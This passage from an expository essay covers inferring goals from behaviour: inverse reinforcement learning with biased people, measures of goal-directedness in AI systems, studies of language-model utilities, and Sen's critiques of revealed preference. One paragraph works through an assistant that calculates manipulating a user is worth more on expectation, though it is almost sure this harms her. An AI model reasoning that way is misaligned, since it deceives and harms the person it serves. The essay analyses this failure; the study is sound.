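| Sophisticated | Knows she would go in, which is worth −1, so takes the longer street at −0.5 | She never gets there |

The rewards are the same in every row. A woman who dislikes pastry so much that the smell bothers her would also take the longer street.

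The two explanations give very different readings of the earlier bakery calculation, in which the open bakery lowered the value of the short street by 3.58, or as much as 16 minutes of walking. If she dislikes the smell, 3.58 measures her dislike. If she is a sophisticated discounter who always gives in at the door, it measures how bad eating a pastry looks from the corner. With pleasure P and later cost C, this means

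P/2 − C/3 = −3.58

She gives in only if P is greater than C/2. Together, the two conditions require P to be more than 21.5, which is enough to offset 98 minutes of walking. The same evenings are evidence of either a moderate dislike of the bakery or an intense love of pastry followed by even greater regret. A different k would change the 21.5, but she would still enjoy the pastry.

Closing the longer street for an evening would help distinguish the two women, because the one who dislikes the smell would walk past the bakery and the tempted one would go in. But the tempted woman's behaviour could still be explained by a perfectly rational planner with a reward function that penalises entering the bakery's street and rewards buying a pastry once she is there, so it would not show whether an assistant ordering her groceries should buy pastries.

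Evans and colleagues compared their model's inferences with people's judgements. In one test, a character ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, reaching the café by the detour that avoids temptation. The model gave a 59% probability that the character preferred the café, whereas a model that didn't account for temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) judged that the character preferred the café.

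In another test, people wrote their own explanations of a single trip. The three kinds of explanation that people found most plausible also ranked highest in the model, with false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation in both rankings. Temptation explains a trip only if the café is better than the doughnuts by a moderate amount, so the model needs more evidence to favour it.

Agreement with human judges is evidence that the model has captured some shared normative assumptions. It can't show that the inferred preferences are correct, because the character on the map had no preferences. The near-even split over the café also suggests that people's judgements may agree only to a limited extent, even in a simple case.

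### Learning the mistakes from data

There are too many human biases to write down one by one, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. The impossibility result meant they still needed assumptions, so they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This alone doesn't rule out the reversed planner and reward, so they also assumed either that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

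When the rewards for some tasks are known, the observer first trains a neural network to imitate planning by turning those reward functions into the observed policies. The observer then freezes the network and searches for the reward functions that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. Under the other assumption, the network learns the planner and the rewards together, with a constraint that pulls the planner towards optimal planning.

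The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around a grid. Some were naive or sophisticated discounters, some over- or underestimated the chance that a move would go as planned, and some could see only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues describe their findings as mixed. Learning the planner could give better inferred rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, so an exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. Better neural planners could change that result, but the method would still need its assumptions. All versions of it assume that people have the same biases in different tasks, which may not be true.

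### People who are still learning what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. For example, a person might watch a range of films, including some she dislikes, before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers two kinds of learner, each watched by an observer who sees the learner's actions but not the rewards she receives.

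A no-regret learner's average loss per step, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. An observer can work out her best action in each state by predicting that she will repeat what she last did there. In general the observer can't learn anything more, because someone who always takes her favourite street never shows how she ranks the others.

The other learner follows the softmax formula using her current estimates of the rewards, which converge on the true values. The observer can count how often she takes each action and apply the logit formula backwards, as if she had known her preferences all along. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this method's average error shrinks towards zero if she learns fast enough and keeps taking every action occasionally. The results are purely theoretical and assume that the amount of noise is known. Guarantees for two other measures of error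 are still conjectures.

Suppose the woman has just moved to the area. On her first 30 evenings when the bakery is open, she takes each street half the time, and after that she takes the longer one 80% of the time. After 100 evenings she has taken it about 71 times, so the observer infers a difference in value of ln(71/29), or 0.90, instead of the correct 1.39. After 1,000 evenings the estimate is 1.33.

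Her early evenings can also help distinguish dislike from temptation if the observer sees what she does at the bakery. If she dislikes pastry, she will probably try one or two and stop. If she loves it, she will go in whenever she passes, and switch streets only as she learns how she feels afterwards. An observer who threw out the early evenings as mistakes would lose this evidence.

Even a lasting error can be informative when the observer knows what the error is. Suppose someone is near a dangerous hole and could reach one of two rewards by passing it.

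In *Human irrationality* (2021), a perfectly rational person avoids the hole regardless of which reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer can infer which one it is.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume instead that a person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some situations than in others. Their method trains several policies on the same reward function. Each policy counts rewards explicitly over a different number of steps and estimates the rest. Another network then learns how to mix these policies in each situation.

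They tested it on recordings of 52 people guiding a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what people did in episodes kept out of training.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial method, with unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Foresight fixed within each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
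| Foresight that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting foresight vary within an episode adds three or four percentage points over a fixed depth. Direct imitation still predicts best, so the reasons to use the new method are the quality of its rewards and its measure of foresight.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues found that the rewards they inferred had an average correlation of about 0.75 with those from the standard method in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Two training runs of the same method agreed only slightly more closely, so the better model of planning improved predictions without changing the inferred rewards much. The researchers did not compare the rewards with a known true reward function, so their results don't show which method inferred rewards more accurately. More anxious participants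 varied their foresight less in the crossing task, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for game scores.

### What a wrong model of error costs

Every model of human error is wrong to some extent. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which mismatches do no harm. The observer assumes that people turn rewards into behaviour by a process f, when the true process is g. With unlimited data, the observer settles on a reward function R̂ for which

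f(R̂) = g(R)

where R is the true one. The assumed model is robust if R̂ is always equivalent to R, for example because both rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate prove that this happens exactly when g behaves like f applied to a harmlessly altered reward function, such as one with a different scale.

A wrong estimate of the noise level passes this test because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. Ignoring temptation fails it, since a person who loves pastry and avoids the bakery to resist it can appear to dislike the bakery.

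The mismatch need not be large. Suppose the woman has a usual street and two alleys, and chooses by the softmax formula with β = 1. She would deliberately take the first alley on one evening in 10,000 and the second on one in 1,000, so she likes the first less. But on one evening in 100 she is on the phone and takes the first alley by mistake.

| | True value, compared with her usual street | Inferred value |
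|---|---|---|
| First alley | −9.2 | −4.6 |
| Second alley | −6.9 | −6.9 |

The assumed model is wrong on only one evening in a hundred, yet the observer ranks the alleys in the wrong order. If her usual street closes, a navigation app that relies on the inferred rewards will send her down the alley she likes least. Under the logit formula, rare actions strongly affect the inferred rewards, and most of the rare actions in the data are slips.

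In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Some small mismatches do little damage, but an observer who doesn't know the true process behind the behaviour can't easily tell which kind they have.

In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans calculate what two models would infer about a procrastinator's goals. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last possible day. After six days, a model that allows only for random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes her behaviour to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns close to its starting value. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns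 a high probability to her not caring.

Predicting people's behaviour accurately is a poor safeguard against misreading their goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal but gets some details of the plan wrong may score lower, in which case an algorithm that selects for accuracy would choose the worse account of what the person wants. The mistake would show up if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because the first model predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work.

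An assistant that can influence people may also have a reason to manipulate them. A company might show manipulative adverts and conclude from the resulting sales that people really like the product. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the adverts may have changed what people want, or may have damaged their planners without changing their wants. Suppose an assistant thinks there is only a 1% chance that manipulating a woman would really change what she wants. It can serve her present goals, worth 10, or manipulate her into pursuing something very easy to get, worth 200 if her wants really changed and 9 if they did not. Manipulation is worth about 10.9 on average, so the assistant would choose it, although it is 99% sure that this makes her worse off.

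More data would correct only some of these errors. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would inevitably relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined circumstances. People who doubt the theory do so because of what they know about addiction.

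## Attributing goals to language models and other artificial systems

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goal from its behaviour, on the assumption that the agent has one. That assumption is usually safe for people. A language model may have no goals, but the method would still return a reward function for it, because any behaviour fits some reward function. An observer therefore has to decide whether it makes sense to attribute goals to such a system before asking what they are.

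### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. When we take the physical stance, we instead predict behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares explaining a system by its goals with explaining it by its mechanism, using a stone, a thermostat and a program that plays the board game go. Saying that a falling stone "wants to reach the ground" does not explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict that path directly. The go program's network contains a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is a short and useful description, even when the network picks its moves without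 looking ahead.

The thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. Dennett accepted that we can just about take the intentional stance toward a thermostat. Critics can reply that if a thermostat has goals, having goals means very little. Some researchers therefore define agency more strictly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) sets aside the "broad and metaphorical" sense in which a thermostat is like an agent, and cites philosophers who require an agent to reflect on its own motives or respond to reasons. Others keep Dennett's test but require a goal to predict behaviour better than some explanation without goals.

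### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The "device" explanation is that each move depends only on the previous move and on what is directly in front of the triangle. The "agent" explanation is that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional errors.

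The observer calculates how probable the triangle's path would be under each explanation, averaging over all the device's possible rules, or over the agent's four goals and its possible error rates. If the two explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

| Path | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
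|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

An inefficient path can be strong evidence of a goal if the balloon is hard to reach by following simple rules. The random path fits both explanations badly, but the method has to divide the probability between them.

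The result also depends on which goals the observer considers. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the agent could have only one goal, the odds favoured the device explanation by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for a change of goal, the odds favoured the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one. Similarly, they classify a triangle that follows walls as a device, but they considered only balloons as possible goals.

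A more general version would consider every possible computer program as a device, giving shorter programs more weight. But one such program works out the best way to reach a goal and carries it out. The device explanation can therefore imitate any agent by adding a fixed amount to the program's length, which limits how strongly any behaviour can support the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. They acknowledge that this could make everything look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning, and propose a further penalty on goals to compensate. The result then depends partly on how the observer sets the penalties.

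### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. They ask how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than chance does. To calculate the score for a particular goal, the observer

1. works out how a softmax chooser with that goal would behave at every level of β, from random to perfectly accurate
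2. finds the β that best predicts the system's actions
3. subtracts the accuracy of a purely random prediction.

For a single decision among n actions, this gives

score = max over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best softmax model also gives that move a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random prediction gives ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

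A thermostat that always picks the better of two settings would also score 0.69 on each decision, so the measure does not exclude thermostats. It also does not distinguish pursuit from avoidance. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

Easy goals produce low scores, since a system could achieve them by accident. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world by enlarging the area that counted as the goal. The best policy's score for that goal fell, but its score stayed high when the algorithm could search for any goal that fitted the policy's behaviour. The policy always went to the nearest squares in the area, so it appeared to have the narrower goal of reaching only those squares.

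The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would reveal little. The observer has to choose some effect of the text to score and be able to run other policies in the same environment to see their effects.

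Rajcic and Søgaard conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that wants cheese would score zero in a maze that has none, since nothing it does affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that moves towards cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If two mice respond to each other's moves, calculating their goal-directedness can become intractable.

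The missing cheese is the least serious of these objections, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as evidence of a goal and say that a lack of evidence doesn't prove there is none. Rajcic and Søgaard also describe a proposal by Tom Everitt and colleagues to measure first what a system can do, and then how fully it uses those abilities for a given task. The objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer, because every description the observer tries may get a similar score. But Dennett's test is about what is useful to an observer, so the lack of objectivity is a problem only for those who wanted a measure that doesn't depend on the observer.

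### Utilities from forced choices

Research on the preferences of language models involves three claims. The first is that a model's choices are coherent, meaning that a single ranking fits them. The second is that a goal causes those choices and affects the model's other behaviour. The third is that this goal still guides the model in unfamiliar situations. Most of the evidence concerns coherence.

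Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 23 language models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually repeated each prompt ten times and presented every pair in both orders. They then fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise, in which each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ²:

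P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested, compared with the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The utility functions also fitted the preferences of larger models better. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

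Mazeika and colleagues inferred some alarming preferences. For example, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated this ratio by fitting a curve U(N) = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₂ − b₁)/a). When a model responds only weakly to the number of lives, a is small, and even a slight preference for one country produces a large exchange rate. The ten-to-one ratio may therefore partly reflect insensitivity to the number of lives.

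Answers can also depend on the order of the options. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. In either order, it chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as expressing indifference, and show that averaging over both orders makes the utility functions fit much better. A slight bias towards the letter A would produce the same pattern, because it would matter only when the options were close in value. Averaging is sensible in either case, but it hides how often the order determined the answer. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version changed little across seven languages, different phrasings and different labels for the options.

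In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of statements proves little, and they test whether the preferences extend to new statements. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' statements and used three weaker and three stronger versions of each. They had models choose between these seven versions and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should choose a stronger version at least as often as a weaker one. The table shows how often three sizes of GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven versions.

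| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason before answering helped at every size, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is strict, since a single small dip counts as a failure. Other language models wrote the statements and checked their order, so some failures may be disagreements between models about which version is better. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply increases with scale.

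Language models' estimates of other people's preferences can also be inconsistent. If a person would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, swapping the clock for the lamp should be worth $20 to them. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested estimates like these and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. This is a problem for software that uses a language model to infer what its user wants, but it isn't evidence about the model's own goals.

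When a model's choices are inconsistent, an observer can estimate its preferences and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with fifteen economic choice tests, assuming that a model sometimes answers at random and otherwise follows the softmax formula. It compares the results with preferences inferred from strategic games. As when studying people, the observer has to assume what counts as an error.

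### Do the preferences cause anything?

A coherent ranking may describe only how a model answers questions about rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether preferences also motivate models to do better work. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low.

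A panel of three language models compared the entries without seeing the promises. The table shows how often they preferred the entry written under the first condition, leaving out ties.

| Comparison | First entry preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
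| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The others show that the models could improve their work and that the judges could detect the improvement. The models also wrote worse entries when the promised outcome was harmful, so they were not ignoring the promises.

This is good evidence that the fitted utilities did not motivate the models' writing, but they may still affect other behaviour. A professional translator may prefer one charity to another but work equally hard for both. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, although the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

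Mazeika and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, and that in larger models its accuracy approached that of the fitted utilities. The internal activity therefore contains information about the utilities. To show that this information causes the model's choices, researchers would have to change the activity and see whether the choices changed as predicted.

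### Recovering rewards from trained models

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models. Developers train many of these models with a reward based on human judgements. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats such a model's outputs as expert demonstrations and uses a margin-based method to look for the reward behind them. Unlike people, these models have a true training reward, so researchers with access to it can check the result. But a model's goal may differ from the reward used to train it. If politeness and honesty earned the same reward throughout training, the model may have learned to pursue either.

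*Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that even training a model to copy example answers can count as inverse reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). Without discounting, the log-probability of each token is its reward plus a potential-shaping term. The shaping terms add up to the same amount for every reply to a given prompt, so the reply with the highest total reward is the most probable one. A reward for each token can be useful for further training, but it isn't evidence of a goal, and neither is any other reward built from choice probabilities.

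### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Suppose a program always goes to the cheese in mazes where the cheese is next to a red door. Its goal may be the cheese or the door, and both goals predict its behaviour perfectly until someone moves the cheese away from the door. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a "true" goal would keep predicting the system's behaviour when conditions change, and they leave finding such goals to future work.

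Even an observer who knows a system's goal may not be able to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility according to its own model of cause and effect. The observer can see how well each action turns out in the training environment, and the agent's beliefs about that environment are correct. But the observer doesn't know the rest of the agent's model.

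Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at level 1 and the rest are at level 0. At level 1, treatment A works for everyone and B works for half. At level 0, each works for a third of patients. The system will now treat patients who all take another drug that sets their blood pressure to level 1.

Nothing changes for the 40% who would have been at level 1 anyway. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment at level 1, so the system could believe anything about how they would respond. It could expect A to work for between 40% and 100% of all patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. The observer therefore cannot rule out either choice, even though A did better in training.

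The prediction would be safer if the new situation were more like the old one. If 90% of patients in training had been at level 1, with the same success rates at that level, the system would have to expect A to work for at least 90% of patients and B for at most 55%, so it would choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove a general condition under which an observer can rule out at least one action after a known intervention like this. When the condition fails for an action, some internal model that fits all the data would make the agent choose it.

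They also relax their assumptions. In the table, treatment A's lead is the success rate the system expects from A minus the rate it expects from B. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lead must be above zero.

| Case | A's lead is at least | B's lead is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The system's beliefs about training may be slightly wrong | −0.55 | −0.88 |
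| The system pursues a proxy that counts at least 90% of real successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| 90% of new patients are at level 1, for unknown reasons | −0.55 | −1.00 |
| The system knows only that something about blood pressure has changed | −1.00 | −1.00 |

In the last case, past behaviour does not show which treatment the system will choose. The same is true if the system pursues a proxy and the observer knows nothing about how that proxy relates to real success. Someone studying a language model is closer to this position, because they know neither its goal nor its internal model. Even under the original assumptions, an observer can never learn some of an agent's beliefs from behaviour alone, such as whether it believes that a patient would have fared equally well as a member of a different group.

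Observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range of possible goals if its beliefs are correct in each one. In the medical example, the system would only need to learn from a trial in which the second drug had already set every patient's blood pressure to level 1. Its expectations for the new patients would then have to match the trial's results, and the observer could interpret its choice.

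## How inferred preferences differ from what people value

Suppose an observer accounts for noise, bias and false belief, and infers a preference ranking that correctly predicts everything a person would choose. Economists have used such rankings to describe people's choices, but also to represent their interests, measure their welfare and summarise what they think should be done. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen questioned whether one ranking could do all of this. He thought a person must be "a bit of a fool" to have no use for the distinctions between these concepts.

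### Choosing against one's own welfare

Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people, sympathy and commitment. A woman has sympathy if hearing about torture makes her feel ill, and she will feel better if the torture stops. She has a commitment if hearing about it doesn't make her feel worse off, but she thinks it is wrong and is ready to do something about it.

Suppose a sympathetic donor and a committed donor each give $50 to a campaign against torture. An observer who measures people's welfare by their choices will conclude that giving made both donors better off. That may be true of the sympathetic donor, but the committed donor has given up $50 and gained nothing for herself.

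An economist can still fit a utility function to the committed donor by including other people's suffering in it. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, disagrees with Sen largely about how to use the word "preference". He defines a preference as a ranking that takes account of everything the person considers relevant, including her duties. Under this definition, commitment doesn't prevent an economist from predicting her choices. But satisfying her preferences need not make her better off, so the gap Sen identified between choice and welfare remains.

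Sen proposed describing people with a ranking of rankings. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012), a blog post about the essay, gives the example of someone who wishes she liked vegetarian food more. She ranks lamb above the vegetarian dish but would rather have the opposite ranking. If she acts on this wish and orders the vegetarian dish, she looks like someone who simply likes vegetables, and if she orders the lamb, her behaviour doesn't show the wish at all. Sen concluded that economists would need introspection and discussion as well as observed choices to study commitment. He left open how much commitment matters in practice, and expected the answer to vary from field to field. It presumably matters less when people buy soap than when they vote or decide how hard to work.

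### Choices that depend on the menu

The axioms of revealed preference classify certain patterns of choice as inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

In his best-known example, a dinner guest can take an apple from a basket or take nothing. If there is only one apple, she takes nothing, because she thinks it rude to take the last one. If there are two, she takes one. Her choice between the same apple and nothing has reversed, which violates the weak axiom. But she hasn't made a mistake, and she likes apples just as much in both cases. A household assistant that had seen only the first dinner might wrongly infer that she dislikes apples and stop buying them.

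Sen also imagined someone who accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance, but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The added option changes what the guest believes about the host.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, show how to change the theory to handle cases like the apple. For each menu, they exclude the options that a norm forbids and compare the person's choice only with the options that remain. When there is one apple, the norm forbids taking it, so the guest's leaving it reveals nothing about her taste for apples. When there are two, she may take either, and doing so reveals that she prefers an apple to nothing. The same ranking therefore fits both choices. Describing the outcomes in more detail resolves the tea case. The guest prefers staying at home to having tea in a house where people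 take cocaine, but she prefers tea to staying at home if she presumes the house is free of it.

Both repairs depend on information that the choices do not contain, which supports Sen's main point. The observer has to know the rule against taking the last apple, or what an offer of cocaine suggests. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on which norms an observer may assume. If the observer could invent norms after seeing the choices, any behaviour would pass the test, because the observer could claim that a norm forbade everything except what the person took.

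### False beliefs and adapted preferences

Hausman objects to defining preferences by choice because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to a life with her, even though that life was available to him.

Hausman also pointed out that economists use preferences to explain behaviour even when nobody acts on them. Suppose a shopkeeper keeps her prices high because she expects a rival to start a price war if she cuts them. The rival's preference for a price war over losing customers helps explain the high prices, but the rival never has to choose between the two.

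An accurate account of what someone wants can also be a poor guide to what is good for her, because she may have learned to want only what she can get. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) cites Sen's later work for the point that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. A woman who grew up where girls rarely finished school might turn down a free place on a course and say, sincerely, that studying is not for her. Her choice and her words agree, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Sen's evidence included a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widows were far less likely than widowers to report poor health. He thought the widows had grown used to deprivation.

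An observer who overrides preferences on these grounds may be imposing their own. People also adapt in ways they have good reason to endorse, as when someone who can no longer run comes to love swimming. The woman's choice would be better evidence if she had a real opportunity to study, with friends who were doing the same, and could then change her mind. The choices she made without that opportunity can't show what she would do if she had it.

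### The case for studying only choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied to critics of this kind in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, first circulated in 2005. They argued that economic models predict choices and don't describe what goes on in the brain, so psychological evidence cannot refute them. On this account, economists who call a policy an improvement for someone mean only that she would choose it, and they leave the question of whether it would make her happy to therapists. This division of labour is reasonable for a forecaster, who can use the same model whether buyers calculate, follow habits or copy their neighbours.

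Johanna Thoma defended the approach against Hausman's objection in 2021. She accepts that an economist must know something about how a person sees her options. Romeo, for instance, chose death because he thought the alternative was life without Juliet. But Thoma argues that once the economist has described the options as the person sees them, preferences can still be patterns in what the person chooses, with no further claim about her mind. This seems right as a defence of using the approach for prediction, though it gives up Samuelson's hope of doing without mental states altogether.

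The defence is weaker when someone wants to help a person and not just predict her choices. Governments ask economists questions much like "What would help her?" whenever they tax tobacco or choose the default contribution to a pension, although Gul and Pesendorfer could answer that what would help her isn't an economic question.

### Judging welfare when choices conflict

Economists who do want to answer such questions face people whose choices change with the circumstances. *Beyond Revealed Preference*, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published in 2009, sets out a way to judge welfare from conflicting choices without first deciding which of them were mistakes. They separate the menu from the conditions under which a person chooses, such as the time of day or the order in which a shop displays its goods. These are conditions that affect the choice but that the observer thinks should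 not affect how good the options are. Then

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, under any of the conditions

P* means "is unambiguously better than". Suppose a woman can order a pastry this evening for eight o'clock tomorrow morning, or wait and buy the same pastry at the bakery counter and eat it at the same time. She will pay up to 50 cents if she orders this evening, but up to $2 at the counter.

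| Price | Evening before | At the counter | Conclusion about her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | Buys | Buys | Better off buying |
| $1 | Declines | Buys | None |
| $3 | Declines | Declines | Better off not buying |

An economist can therefore say that the pastry is worth between 50 cents and $2 to her. This range is useful for evaluating a policy that cuts the price from $3 to 40 cents, but not one that cuts it from $1.50 to $1.

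Bernheim and Rangel let economists narrow the range by discarding choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood her options. If the bakery hides its prices until customers pay, an economist could ignore her choices at the counter and conclude that a pastry at $1 makes her worse off. Temptation alone would not justify ignoring those choices, because she would still understand what she was buying.

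The method is cautious: each new condition gives the person another chance to contradict herself, so adding conditions can only remove conclusions. This may leave someone who is easily swayed with almost no unambiguous preferences. But a person who always gives in has very clear preferences by this method, so a smoker who wants to quit but smokes under every condition counts as unambiguously better off smoking.

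Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose if she made no errors. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden called this "preference purification". They objected that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, with stable preferences that would emerge if someone removed the shell. In their view, psychology gives no reason to believe in this inner agent.

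In one thought experiment, a person has unlimited attention, memory and self-control, but ordinary human feelings. In a cafeteria, he wants cake when the cake is at the front of the display and fruit when it is not. He knows that the display affects him, and he makes no error in reasoning. He feels more like eating cake when he sees it first. If his desires still depend on the display when he makes no mistakes, there may be no hidden preference between cake and fruit to discover. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* questions a related inference, that people are irrational because an economic model fails to describe them.

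Hausman replied that correcting mistakes doesn't require an inner agent. If someone picks the more expensive of two identical pension funds because they misread the charges, we can say what they would have chosen otherwise, and they will usually agree. Bernheim has also argued that his method doesn't presuppose consistent preferences, since it records a conflict wherever well-informed choices conflict. Both replies work well for mistakes about facts, but they don't resolve the cafeteria case, and temptation is more like that case than the pension one. To call the woman's evening choice the real one and her choice at the counter a lapse, someone has to decide which choice should count.

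### When engagement and satisfaction diverge

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. The paper then models the user of an online platform as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and explicitly counts only system 2's preferences as the user's own.

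After each post or video, system 2 remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and every item costs W in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. Once system 2 has had enough, it would like to leave. But after each item there is a probability p that system 1 has already moved on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The average number of items in a visit is

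1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

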